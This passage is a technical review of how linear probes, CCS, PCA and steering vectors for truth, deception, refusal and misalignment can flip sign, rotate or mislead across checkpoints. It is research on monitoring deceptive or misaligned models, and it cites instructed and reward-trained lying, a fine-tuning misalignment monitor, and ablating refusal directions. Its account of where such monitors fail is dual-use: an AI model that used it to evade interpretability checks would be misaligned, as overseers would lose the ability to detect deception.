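### Partly matching labels in deception data

Perfect aliasing is the extreme case. Probes for deception often learn from pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, as in the work of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, so their labels record the instruction instead of whether the model lied. If both instructions appear equally often, and obeying the deceptive one requires a lie, the instruction label matches the lying label at the rate

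γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is the fraction of answers that are lies under that instruction. If the model never lies under the honest instruction and always lies under the deceptive one, γ is 1 and the data cannot separate the labels. In the ally and rival game, Jayabahu measured a rate of 1.000 for Gemma-2-9B with one pair of instructions and 0.865 across five pairs.

Even partial matching can leave the sign uncertain. Jayabahu trained probes to detect the deceptive instruction in four of the five wordings, then checked whether the probes' scores on the fifth tracked actual lying. Only two wordings produced enough lies and enough refusals to lie for a test. The final-layer AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so higher scores went with lying under the first wording but with honesty under the second.

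The problem also affects claims that truth directions "flip". In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to assess statements incorrectly. Its accuracy on simple affirmative statements was 97% under an honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Probes trained separately under each instruction could predict the instructed answer, which Long and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model keeps the facts and changes its answer late. But at 10% accuracy, the model's output is almost the exact opposite of the truth, so we can't tell whether a probe trained only under the deceptive instruction tracks the truth or the output.

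### Arbitrary features also satisfy the CCS loss

CCS, which learns from contrast pairs without labels, leaves the meaning of the positive end even more open. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature, such as an even number of words, and 0 otherwise. If p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q), the probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both parts of the loss are zero.

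Their second theorem extends the sign ambiguity of CCS from the whole dataset to single questions. With the symmetric confidence loss, replacing p with 1 − p on any question leaves that question's loss unchanged, so doing this for any subset of questions leaves the total unchanged. For n questions, 2ⁿ labellings therefore have exactly the same loss, and only one of them is correct on every question.

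In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some linear probe can usually fit almost any labelling of the 1,000 activations from 500 contrast pairs, though not every labelling of a large dataset. The probe that training finds then depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this by adding distracting features to prompts. They appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and ran CCS on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The probes' accuracy at predicting sentiment fell to 50%, while many of them identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included a character called Alice and her opinion of the review, the probes predicted that opinion.

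Another of their experiments is closer to the ally and rival game. In the examples, Alice always classified texts about companies incorrectly and all other texts correctly. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using labelled texts about other topics. The CCS probes differed only in their random start, but almost half of them then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while staying accurate on other topics. Choosing the sign with labels did not prevent this, because Alice's answers matched the correct ones on all the labelled texts.

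*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, still trains CCS without labels and then uses training labels only to decide whether to flip its score. This is reasonable for a benchmark whose test questions resemble its training questions, but it can't rule out that CCS has found a feature like Alice's opinion.

### Polarity-aware CCS

A later response tests whether a CCS probe treats opposite statements consistently. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, paired safe and harmful statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". They added "Yes" or "No" to each, giving four probabilities: s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement, and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. Their two metrics are

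polar consistency = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] · sign(s⁺ − h⁺) · sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

contradiction index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻.

If the probe treats agreeing with the safe statement like rejecting the harmful one, polar consistency is close to zero. A negative value means the preference between the statements changes with the "Yes" or "No" ending. A probe that always outputs 0.5 also has a polar consistency of zero, but its contradiction index is 0.5, compared with nearly zero for a confident and consistent probe.

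Sadiekh and colleagues applied the metrics to 16 models. In the larger models, switching between rephrased and negated statements changed polar consistency by 0.030 on average and the contradiction index by 0.073. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322, so the metrics respond to negation.

Neither metric shows which end of the direction is safe. Replacing every p by 1 − p leaves polar consistency unchanged, and it leaves the contradiction index unchanged when the four probabilities add up to two. In the paper's illustration, a probe that favours safe statements scores 0.001 and 0.17, and one that favours harmful statements scores 0.003 and 0.20. The metrics can detect an incoherent probe, but a probe that coherently follows Alice's opinion could still score well.

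### A sign for detection and a sign for control

A direction that detects a property may also steer the model when added to its activations. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no relationship between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples lie and how well the vector steers (R² = 0.002). Researchers usually assume, however, that adding a truth direction makes answers more truthful.

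Jayabahu found that the better detector could be the weaker steering vector. At layer 32 of the instructed Gemma model, Jayabahu added varying amounts of the ally-fit and mixed-fit directions and measured how often the model answered rivals truthfully when the true bit was 1. The rate ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-fit direction, but only from 37% to 52% with the mixed-fit direction. Since each addition was the same on every trial, the result can't show whether the ally-fit direction changed the model's representation of the truth or just made it more likely to answer 1.

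Schouten and Bloem explain geometrically why detection and control can need different directions. A detector needs a vector n that separates the classes, while an intervention needs the vector t that moves a negative example to its positive counterpart, x⁺ = x⁻ + αt. These vectors can point in different directions, as the logistic regression and difference-of-means vectors can. But if α is positive and n scores x⁺ above x⁻, then n·t must be positive, so the two can't point in opposite directions within that layer. A full reversal of control therefore has to come from later computation.

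Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found such reversals in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. They computed difference-of-means vectors for the outputs of single attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They did this for corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. In all 15 combinations of model and concept, they found vectors that scored positive examples higher but suppressed the concept when added. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, but expression of wealth-seeking fell steadily as they added more of the vector.

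Torop and colleagues searched for inverted vectors, chose the three strongest for each combination on validation data, and confirmed them on test data. These 45 vectors show that inversion occurs in every combination tested, but not how common it is among all heads.

To predict the sign without generating text, Torop and colleagues measure how steering one head affects later heads that also detect the concept. They add αμ to the first head, where μ is its difference-of-means vector, and record the change in a later head's score along its own vector. Dividing the average change by the normal standard deviation of that score gives κ(α). The representation response is the slope of κ against α:

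response = Cov(α, κ(α)) / Var(α).

The average response over later heads is negative if adding the vector makes them react as though the concept were absent. This average separated the 45 inverted vectors from 45 ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.91, and classifying them by its sign alone was correct 82% of the time. Torop and colleagues treat the response as a diagnostic for the inversion, not an explanation of it.

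They then used it to correct inference-time intervention, a method that steers many highly discriminative heads at once with the same sign. Flipping the sign for heads with negative average responses improved 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%, and the three exceptions were all in Qwen. The gains are good evidence that the inverted heads matter in practice, though the tests cover only vectors added to attention heads and use a language model to score the generated text.

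### What a flipped direction in a new checkpoint could mean

If a truth direction appears to reverse between two checkpoints, the team needs labelled agreement prompts, where the true and expected answers match, and labelled conflict prompts, where they differ. Ally and rival trials are one example. The team can then compare the old probe, kept frozen, with probes fitted on the new checkpoint.

| Possible cause | What the team would find |
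|---|---|
| Sign convention | The reported vector flips, but the difference between labelled true and false prompts does not |
| Reversed representation | The frozen probe scores below 0.5 on both agreement and conflict prompts |
| The probe follows the model's answer | The frozen probe scores well on agreement prompts and below 0.5 on conflict prompts, while a new mixed-fit probe reads the truth on both |
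| Refitting chose another direction | The refitted probe scores below 0.5 on conflict prompts, while the frozen probe scores well on both kinds |
| Reversed effect on behaviour | The detection scores hold, but adding the direction now has the opposite effect |

Conflict prompts are the deciding test for the middle three rows, but most evaluations don't include them. A high score on agreement prompts can't replace them, because the probes that scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rival trials both scored perfectly on ally trials.

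Conflict prompts require labelled examples of deception, which a team may not have if it has never caught the model lying. The team could instruct the model to lie instead. Jayabahu offers limited support for this substitute. In eight pairs of instructed and reward-trained models that played both roles perfectly, every final-layer ally-fit probe scored 0.000. All eight pairs played the same one-token game, so the match between instructed and reward-trained models may not carry over to longer or unprompted deception.

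The last row requires a separate experiment, in which the team steers both checkpoints by positive and negative amounts and compares their behaviour, because detection scores cannot show how later layers use a direction. The representation response is an easier first check, but its 82% accuracy comes from vectors selected for strong effects, and ordinary vectors are likely to be harder to classify.

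## Rotation inside a subspace

Some properties vary along two or more axes of activation space. Many sets of axes span the same subspace, so the subspace may be stable even when the axes are not. Two checkpoints with identical subspaces can therefore have "first components" that point in very different directions.

### Equal and nearly equal variances

Suppose k singular values of the data matrix all equal s. Their part of the SVD is U(sI)Vᵀ, where U and V hold the k matching columns. For any k × k orthogonal matrix R,

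(UR)(sI)(VR)ᵀ = sURRᵀVᵀ = U(sI)Vᵀ,

so the rotated axes reproduce the data exactly. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, note that only axes with the same variance can rotate among themselves, so PCA determines no axis at all if every variance is equal. They add that software may still return the same arbitrary rotation every time, because the eigenvalues it computes are not exactly equal. Rerunning the code on the same prompts therefore doesn't test an axis. The analyst needs fresh prompts.

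Exact ties are rare in real activations, but near-ties cause similar trouble. Take a plane with variances 1.00 and 0.98 along its two coordinates and no covariance between them, so that the leading axis is the first coordinate. A new sample of prompts, or a little more training, then changes the off-diagonal entry of the covariance matrix from 0 to 0.02. The leading axis turns by an angle θ with

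tan 2θ = (2 × 0.02) / (1.00 − 0.98) = 2,

which gives θ ≈ 32°. If the first variance is 2.00 instead, the same change gives tan 2θ = 0.04/1.02, and the axis turns by only about 1°.

The difference between neighbouring eigenvalues is called the eigengap. The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 uses it to limit how far an axis can turn. In the version that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) proved in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the angle θ between the old and new positions of axis j satisfies

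sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

Here Σ and Σ̂ are the old and new covariance matrices, λⱼ is the jth eigenvalue of Σ, and ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the most that their difference can stretch a unit vector. An axis can turn far only if the change is large compared with the gap between its eigenvalue and the nearest other one. For variances of 2.00 and 0.98, the bound on the sine is 0.04/1.02, which limits the angle to 2.2°, about twice the true angle. For 1.00 and 0.98, the bound is 2, which allows any rotation because a sine never exceeds 1.

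An analyst also needs more prompts when the gap is smaller. If activations are normally distributed, the typical error in the leading axis estimated from n prompts is about √(λ₁λ₂/n)/(λ₁ − λ₂) radians. Reducing this error to 5° takes about 250 prompts when the variances are 2.00 and 0.98, and about 320,000 when they are 1.00 and 0.98.

### Comparing subspaces by principal angles

Davis and Kahan originally stated their theorem for subspaces, which avoids the problem of repeated eigenvalues, as *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains. For the subspace of the top k axes, only the gap between the last axis kept and the first one dropped matters. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives the bound as

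sin Θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁),

where Θ is the largest principal angle between the old and new subspaces. Add a third axis with variance 0.30 to the example with variances 1.00 and 0.98. A change of size 0.02 can now tilt the plane of the first two axes by at most 3.4°, although it can turn the leading axis by 32° within that plane.

The principal angles between two k-dimensional subspaces are θᵢ = arccos σᵢ, where the columns of V and W are orthonormal axes for each subspace and the σᵢ are the singular values of VᵀW, which lie between 0 and 1. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already used. Replacing V by VR, where R is any k × k orthogonal matrix, leaves the singular values unchanged, so the angles don't depend on the choice of axes.

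For example, two checkpoints might give

VᵀW = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6].

The cosine is 0.6 between the first axes and also between the second axes, so each pair is 53° apart. But both singular values are 1, so both principal angles are zero and the planes are identical. If the second checkpoint's plane had instead shared one axis with the original plane and had its other axis perpendicular to that plane, the angles would be 0° and 90°. Analysts should report every angle, because the average of 45° would not show that one dimension was unchanged and the other was new.

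Researchers can also compare the projection matrices VVᵀ and WWᵀ, which likewise stay the same when the axes rotate. Bing, Jin and Zhang (2026) note in *Federated Independent Component Analysis via Spectral Alignment and Robust Aggregation* that this lets researchers combine principal subspaces from several sites without choosing common axes. Individual directions have to be matched and given consistent signs before they can be combined.

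Principal angles require both subspaces to be in the same coordinates, and large subspaces overlap by chance. In the 59 dimensions that Venkatesh and Kurapath found to have appreciable variance, any two 30-dimensional subspaces share at least a line, so their smallest principal angle is always zero. A frozen probe can also fail when every principal angle is zero, for example if the truth direction turns by 90° within the same plane.

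### Factor rotation and varimax

Psychologists met the same ambiguity in the 1930s, when they tried to explain scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. Factor analysis models a person's d test scores as

x = Lf + e,

where f holds k uncorrelated factors with variance 1, L is the d × k matrix of loadings and e is noise specific to each test. The covariance of the scores is LLᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the covariance of the noise. For any orthogonal R, (LR)(LR)ᵀ = LLᵀ, so L and LR fit equally well.

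The choice can change the interpretation completely, as in this made-up example:

| Test | Loadings L | Rotated loadings LR |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.85, 0) |
| Reading | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.85, 0) |
| Algebra | (0.6, −0.6) | (0, 0.85) |
| Geometry | (0.6, −0.6) | (0, 0.85) |

The middle column suggests a general ability plus a contrast between verbal and mathematical skill, while the right-hand column suggests two separate abilities. Both columns imply a covariance of 0.72 between tests of the same kind and zero between tests of different kinds.

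Analysts usually choose R by a criterion that favours simple loadings. The most popular is varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958. If A = LR has n rows and entries aᵢₗ, varimax maximises

Σₗ [ (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢₗ⁴ − ( (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢₗ² )² ].

The varimax criterion is the variance of the squared entries in each column, summed over the columns. It is large when some entries in a column are large and the rest are near zero. In the example it is 0 for L and 0.26 for LR, so varimax selects LR, which separates the two abilities.

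An oblique rotation allows the factors to be correlated. It replaces L with LM and f with M⁻¹f for an invertible M, which leaves Lf unchanged. This suits concepts that are correlated, but the rotation criterion then has more parameters to determine. With two factors of fixed variance, there are two free angles instead of the one in an orthogonal rotation.

With activations, an analyst can apply varimax either to the axes in V or to the prompts' scores in U. Applying it to V favors axes that involve few coordinates, so the result changes if the model's whole coordinate system rotates. Such a rotation leaves U unchanged, and the same prompts can be run through both models, so scores are the better choice for comparing them.

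### When the rotated axes are unique

*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) addresses an old objection to factor rotation. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that every rotation fits equally well when the factors are normally distributed. Two independent normal variables with equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same however it is rotated. By Maxwell's theorem, independent variables have this symmetry only if they are normally distributed. If independent factors have any other distribution, there is evidence of their axes in the data, though not in the covariance matrix.

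Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this evidence to look for axes along which the scores are statistically independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If the underlying factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed, they are identifiable up to sign, scale and order.

Rohe and Zeng prove a similar result for varimax. Given enough data, varimax applied to principal component scores recovers independent factors up to sign and order if each factor has a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, and it equals 3 for a normal variable. Rohe and Zeng show that a sparse factor meets this condition if it is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always. In a finite sample, success also depends on the number of factors and how far their kurtosis exceeds 3, which Han and Zhang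 (2022) study in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*.

Many safety datasets do not meet this condition. A property present in 10% of prompts has a kurtosis of 8.1, but one present in exactly half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. Balancing the classes helps train a probe, but it removes the sparsity that varimax relies on.

A rotated axis counts as a discovery if the data could have contradicted it. The factors should plausibly be independent and non-normal, repeating the analysis on new prompts should give the same axis, and the axis should predict something that the analyst did not use to choose it. In a two-dimensional subspace, it also helps to compute the rotation criterion at every angle. If the curve is nearly flat, many rotations are about equally good, and the reported axis is a convention.

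### Choosing axes for the truth plane

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that true and false statements separate along a plane. They used affirmative and negated statements on six topics, and read activations mainly from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They approximated each activation as

a ≈ μ + τt_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the mean for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so for affirmative statements and points the opposite way for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds t_A = t_G + t_P, while the truth of negated statements varies along t_N = t_G − t_P.

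Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that t_A and t_N span the same plane as t_G and t_P. They prefer the second pair because some statements, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate along t_G but not along t_P. This evidence comes from outside the fit and supports their choice more than convenience alone would.

Two standard criteria, varimax and ICA, would choose different axes for this plane. In balanced data, τ and τp are independent and always ±1. Rotating them by 45° gives (τ + τp)/√2, which is ±√2 for affirmative statements and 0 for negated ones, and (τ − τp)/√2, which is the reverse. This raises the average fourth power from 1 to 2, so varimax would choose the rotated factors, whose directions are t_A and t_N. ICA would keep τ and τp because the rotated factors are not independent, since whenever one is zero, the other is not.

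PCA's axes depend on which kind of variation is larger. In Bürger and colleagues' data, the first component had a cosine of 0.87 with t_G, and the second had a cosine of 0.93 with t_P. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found almost the reverse in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first component of the differences between true and false statements had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The affirmative direction scored an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, and t_A and t_N had a cosine of −0.415. Since t_A·t_N = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖², a negative cosine means t_P is longer than t_G, which explains why PCA puts t_P first.

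The order can also change from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7 the figures were about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. At layer 12 they were about 0.33 each, and in later layers t_G dominated. They conclude that the plane reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth. If the two directions are roughly perpendicular, their near-equal values at layer 12 also mean the eigengap there is tiny. A small change between checkpoints could then swap the first two components, making the "first truth component" appear to turn by 90°.

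This bears on the finding by Bao and colleagues that more capable models have more consistent truth directions. They tested whether probes for affirmative statements also work on negated ones. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct were the two extremes. Among the models in between, the probes beat chance on four of the six topics in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on five in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. In the model of Bürger and colleagues, a difference-of-means probe carries over to negated statements when t_G is longer than t_P, so t_G may be longer relative to t_P in more capable models. But Bao and colleagues tested each model at a single layer, and for Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where t_G and t_P are about equally long. Part of the apparent effect of capability could therefore come from how far through the transition each model's chosen layer is.

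*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives a two-dimensional account, but with different vectors. It fitted separate probes for "is true" and "is false" and found that their directions were not opposites. For the better probe, the two directions had an effective rank of 1.93 out of a possible 2. They may not lie in the plane of t_G and t_P, which could be checked by computing the principal angles between the two planes.

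### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for sets of directions that all control refusal. Given orthonormal vectors b₁, …, bₖ, their cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one positive.

Adding any direction in the cone should make the model refuse more, and removing it from the activations should make the model answer harmful requests. Wollschläger and colleagues trained randomly initialized vectors by gradient descent until the basis vectors and random samples from the cone had both effects. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) adapts the approach to truth.

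A cone has less freedom to rotate than a subspace because its coefficients cannot be negative. A two-dimensional cone with perpendicular edges covers a quarter of a plane. Only one such cone fits if the directions that control refusal span exactly 90°, but if they span 110°, the cone can turn by 20° and still pass every test, so its final position may depend on the random start. Wollschläger and colleagues report that the basis vectors tend to lose their effect first, which suggests that the cone's edges are often close to the limit of this range. The data may therefore constrain the edges, but a single run doesn't show how tightly.

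Principal angles are too coarse for comparing two cones, because a cone and its opposite span the same subspace, even though adding a direction from the opposite cone should reduce refusal. Removing directions can't distinguish them either, because the operation x − r̂r̂ᵀx is the same for r̂ and −r̂. A better test is to sample directions from the old cone, add them to the new checkpoint's activations, and check whether refusal still rises.

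Basis vectors can be perpendicular without being separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction from a model's activations and found that a second direction, perpendicular to the first, became weaker in later layers.

### Fifty-five harmfulness probes

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They applied the SVD to the 55 weight vectors. In every layer but the second-to-last, one axis accounted for at least 95% of the sum of squared singular values.

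If the weight vectors have equal length and every pair has the same cosine c, the leading axis has a share of (1 + 54c)/55. A share of 95% therefore requires c ≈ 0.95, so the 55 probes were nearly identical.

The study's design may explain part of this. Each probe compared ten harmful prompts with the same ten safe prompts, which came from a different dataset. Any difference in style between the datasets, or any peculiarity of those ten safe prompts, would influence all 55 probes. Shah and colleagues also applied the SVD to the raw weights without subtracting their mean, so whatever the probes shared contributed to the leading axis. Training probes for 55 harmless topics against the same safe prompts would show how much of the result is specific to harm.

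The probes' weights are low-dimensional, but they do not capture everything the model represents about harm. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, the new one was still highly accurate. Steering along the leading axis does affect behaviour, and it cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%.

The leading axis is a reasonable candidate for comparison between checkpoints because its eigengap is large. The other 54 axes together account for at most 5% of the total in most layers, so their eigengaps must be small compared with the leading one, and an apparent rotation in any of them could easily be noise.

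### A trait-space monitor

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, applied PCA to changes during training. They wanted to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. They computed difference-of-means directions for seven traits in the original model: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. At each checkpoint, they averaged the activations on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average had moved along each trait's direction. The labels determine the sign of each direction, and the directions cannot rotate between checkpoints because the same seven are used throughout training.

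Four models, four datasets and three random seeds gave 48 drift vectors with seven entries each. The first principal component explained 78.6% of their variance and the others together explained 21.4%. The eigengap is therefore at least 57% of the total variance, and by the Davis–Kahan theorem the axis should be stable. When Nghiem and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, the recomputed component had a cosine of 0.989 to 0.999 with the original, so it rotated by at most about 9°.

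This is good evidence of stability across datasets, with some qualifications. Each recomputation included all four models and kept 36 of the 48 vectors, so high agreement was likely. Components computed for single models agreed less well with the pooled component, with cosines from 0.81 for Qwen to 0.96 for Gemma. The baseline is also higher here than for full activations, because two random directions in seven dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.31. Overlap between the trait directions could have inflated the first component's share of the variance, but that share was still at least 67% after correcting for the overlap.

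A stable axis was not enough for monitoring. In LLaMA and Gemma, harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the model in almost the same direction, with cosines of about 0.98 to the first component in nearly every case. Harmful runs usually moved further, but two LLaMA runs with the same score, about 0.49 in absolute value, had very different misalignment rates. The run trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, below the study's 6% threshold for danger, while the run trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. PCA finds the axis along which the drift vectors vary most without using misalignment rates, so it may discard the differences that matter. The full seven-trait profiles of these two runs did differ.

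Nghiem and colleagues therefore trained a monitor for each model to predict the misalignment rate from all seven trait scores. They tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitors missed about four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged about five of the safe ones (2.0%). The models in these tests were trained with LoRA, which updates only small added matrices. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the size of the drift levelled off within ten training steps, so it no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed.

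## Several directions for one behaviour in one model

Labels remove the sign and rotation ambiguities of PCA, but supervised methods can still return very different directions for one property at one layer of one model. Two probes with equal accuracy can point in different directions, as can two steering vectors with similar effects. Whether this matters depends on how the direction will be used.

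### Many probes fit the same labels

Suppose two coordinates of an activation are both 1 for every harmful training prompt and both −1 for every harmless one. The probes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all classify every prompt correctly, although the first two are at right angles. Held-out prompts from the same source can't distinguish the probes either. The probes disagree only on inputs where the two coordinates differ, such as (1, −1).

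Some freedom of this kind is unavoidable when there are fewer examples than dimensions, as in Tsatsos's experiments, and the penalty on ‖w‖ then picks one answer. In the example it selects (1, 1). The strength of the penalty matters too. At the minimum of the logistic regression loss,

2λw = Σ yᵢxᵢ σ(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

When λ is large, w is close to zero, so the σ factor is nearly the same for all members of a class and the sum is proportional to μ₁ − μ₀. The probe then points along the difference of means. When λ is close to zero and a hyperplane can separate the classes, w grows until only the examples nearest the boundary contribute, and the probe approaches the direction that gives the widest margin between the classes. Analysts usually choose λ by held-out accuracy, so a trivial difference in accuracy can change the direction they report.

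### Reading a signal and showing where it lies

More data doesn't generally bring a probe and a difference of means together, because they estimate different things. Let Δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and let Σ be the covariance within each class. Linear discriminant analysis uses w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ because these weights maximise

(w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw),

the squared gap between the class means relative to the variance within the classes. The weights and Δ are parallel only if Δ is an eigenvector of Σ. That always holds when the noise is equal in every direction, but real activations are far from that case.

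Haufe and colleagues (2014) distinguished filters from patterns in brain recordings, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to neural networks. A filter is a set of weights that reads a signal from the activations while cancelling interference. A pattern is the direction in which the activations move when the signal changes. A linear probe is a filter, and the difference of means is a pattern. A discriminant's weights w satisfy Σw ∝ Δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix and Δ is the difference of means, so an analyst who has only the weights can recover the pattern by multiplying them by Σ.

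A made-up example shows how far apart the two can be. Let T be +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and let N be an unrelated property, such as the formality of the text, with variance 1. The activation has two coordinates,

x₁ = T + 2N + E and x₂ = N,

where E is a little extra noise with variance 0.25. Then Δ = (2, 0), and the covariance within each class is

Σ = [4.25, 2; 2, 1], which gives Σ⁻¹Δ ∝ (1, −2).

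The probe is 63° from the difference of means. Its largest weight is on x₂, which contains no information about harm but lets the probe subtract N from x₁.

| | Difference of means | Discriminant weights |
|---|---|---|
| Direction before scaling | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |
| Score | T + 2N + E | T + E |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| Best AUROC after projecting the direction out | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The probe is a much better detector than the difference of means, but its weights also depend on how N enters the activation. If x₁ contained 0.5N instead of 2N, the weights would be (1, −0.5), 37° from the old ones, while the difference of means would not change. A probe's direction can therefore change because of something unrelated to harm.

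The difference of means is distorted when harmfulness correlates with another feature in the dataset. If harmful prompts were also more formal, with N higher by 1 on average, Δ would become (4, 1), a turn of 14°. Fel and colleagues assume that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate the direction, and balanced prompt pairs are meant to ensure this.

### Weights and mean differences in real models

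Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the gap between weights and patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took single activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the answer was correct, then trained 150 probes to predict the label, one for each of 25 tasks at each of three layers per model.

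The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for Llama (about 73°) and 0.23 for Qwen (about 77°). The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99. This largely follows from algebra, since the two would be exactly parallel for an unpenalised least-squares probe, but it confirms that converting weights to patterns also works for the penalised logistic regression that researchers use.

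The weights were also less repeatable than the difference of means. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the least similar pair. The median cosine for that pair was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, an angle of 33° to 35°, even though any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. For the difference of means it was 0.99, or about 8°. But the AUROC barely changed, with a median standard deviation of 0.011 across the five held-out sets.

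Too few examples can't be the whole explanation. Most tasks had 250 questions, and Llama produced about 200 activations per question. That makes about 50,000 activations for each of those tasks, far more than Llama's 4,096 dimensions, although activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. The exact angles may be unreliable, because Mehrafarin and Konstas computed them on raw activations, and using raw activations made Tsatsos's cosines unstable.

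### Different vectors with similar effects on behaviour

Steering vectors raise a similar problem. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that its 11 refusal directions, though geometrically distinct, had much the same effect when added to the activations. Each moved the model along the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. This may be because the directions shared a core of refusal features, identified with sparse autoencoders, while features specific to each category mainly affected the style of the refusal.

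A shared component can produce this result even when the angles between directions are large. If each direction is c + eᵢ, where the eᵢ are perpendicular to c and to one another and have the same length as c, any two directions are 60° apart but contain the same amount of c. The differences between them still change how the model refuses, but refusal rates don't measure that.

A single vector may also be an average over cases with little in common. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for 36 datasets from 250 prompt pairs each. Steering worked best where the differences for individual pairs pointed the same way as their average. In the least steerable datasets, these differences were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the average. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* built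 vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, but the effects varied widely between samples and often had the wrong sign.

In an extreme case, Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question from activations that did and didn't lead to the right answer, then turned the model's activation towards it just before the model answered. This raised Llama's mean accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they averaged the directions over a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. The separate directions may partly encode each question's answer, so the result is weak evidence about general reasoning, but it shows that averaging directions can remove what made them effective.

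### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath give a more general reason why behaviour can't single out a steering vector. Let h be the activation at the last token of a prompt, and let o be the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. If J is the matrix of derivatives of o with respect to h (the Jacobian), adding αv to h gives

o ≈ o₀ + αJv.

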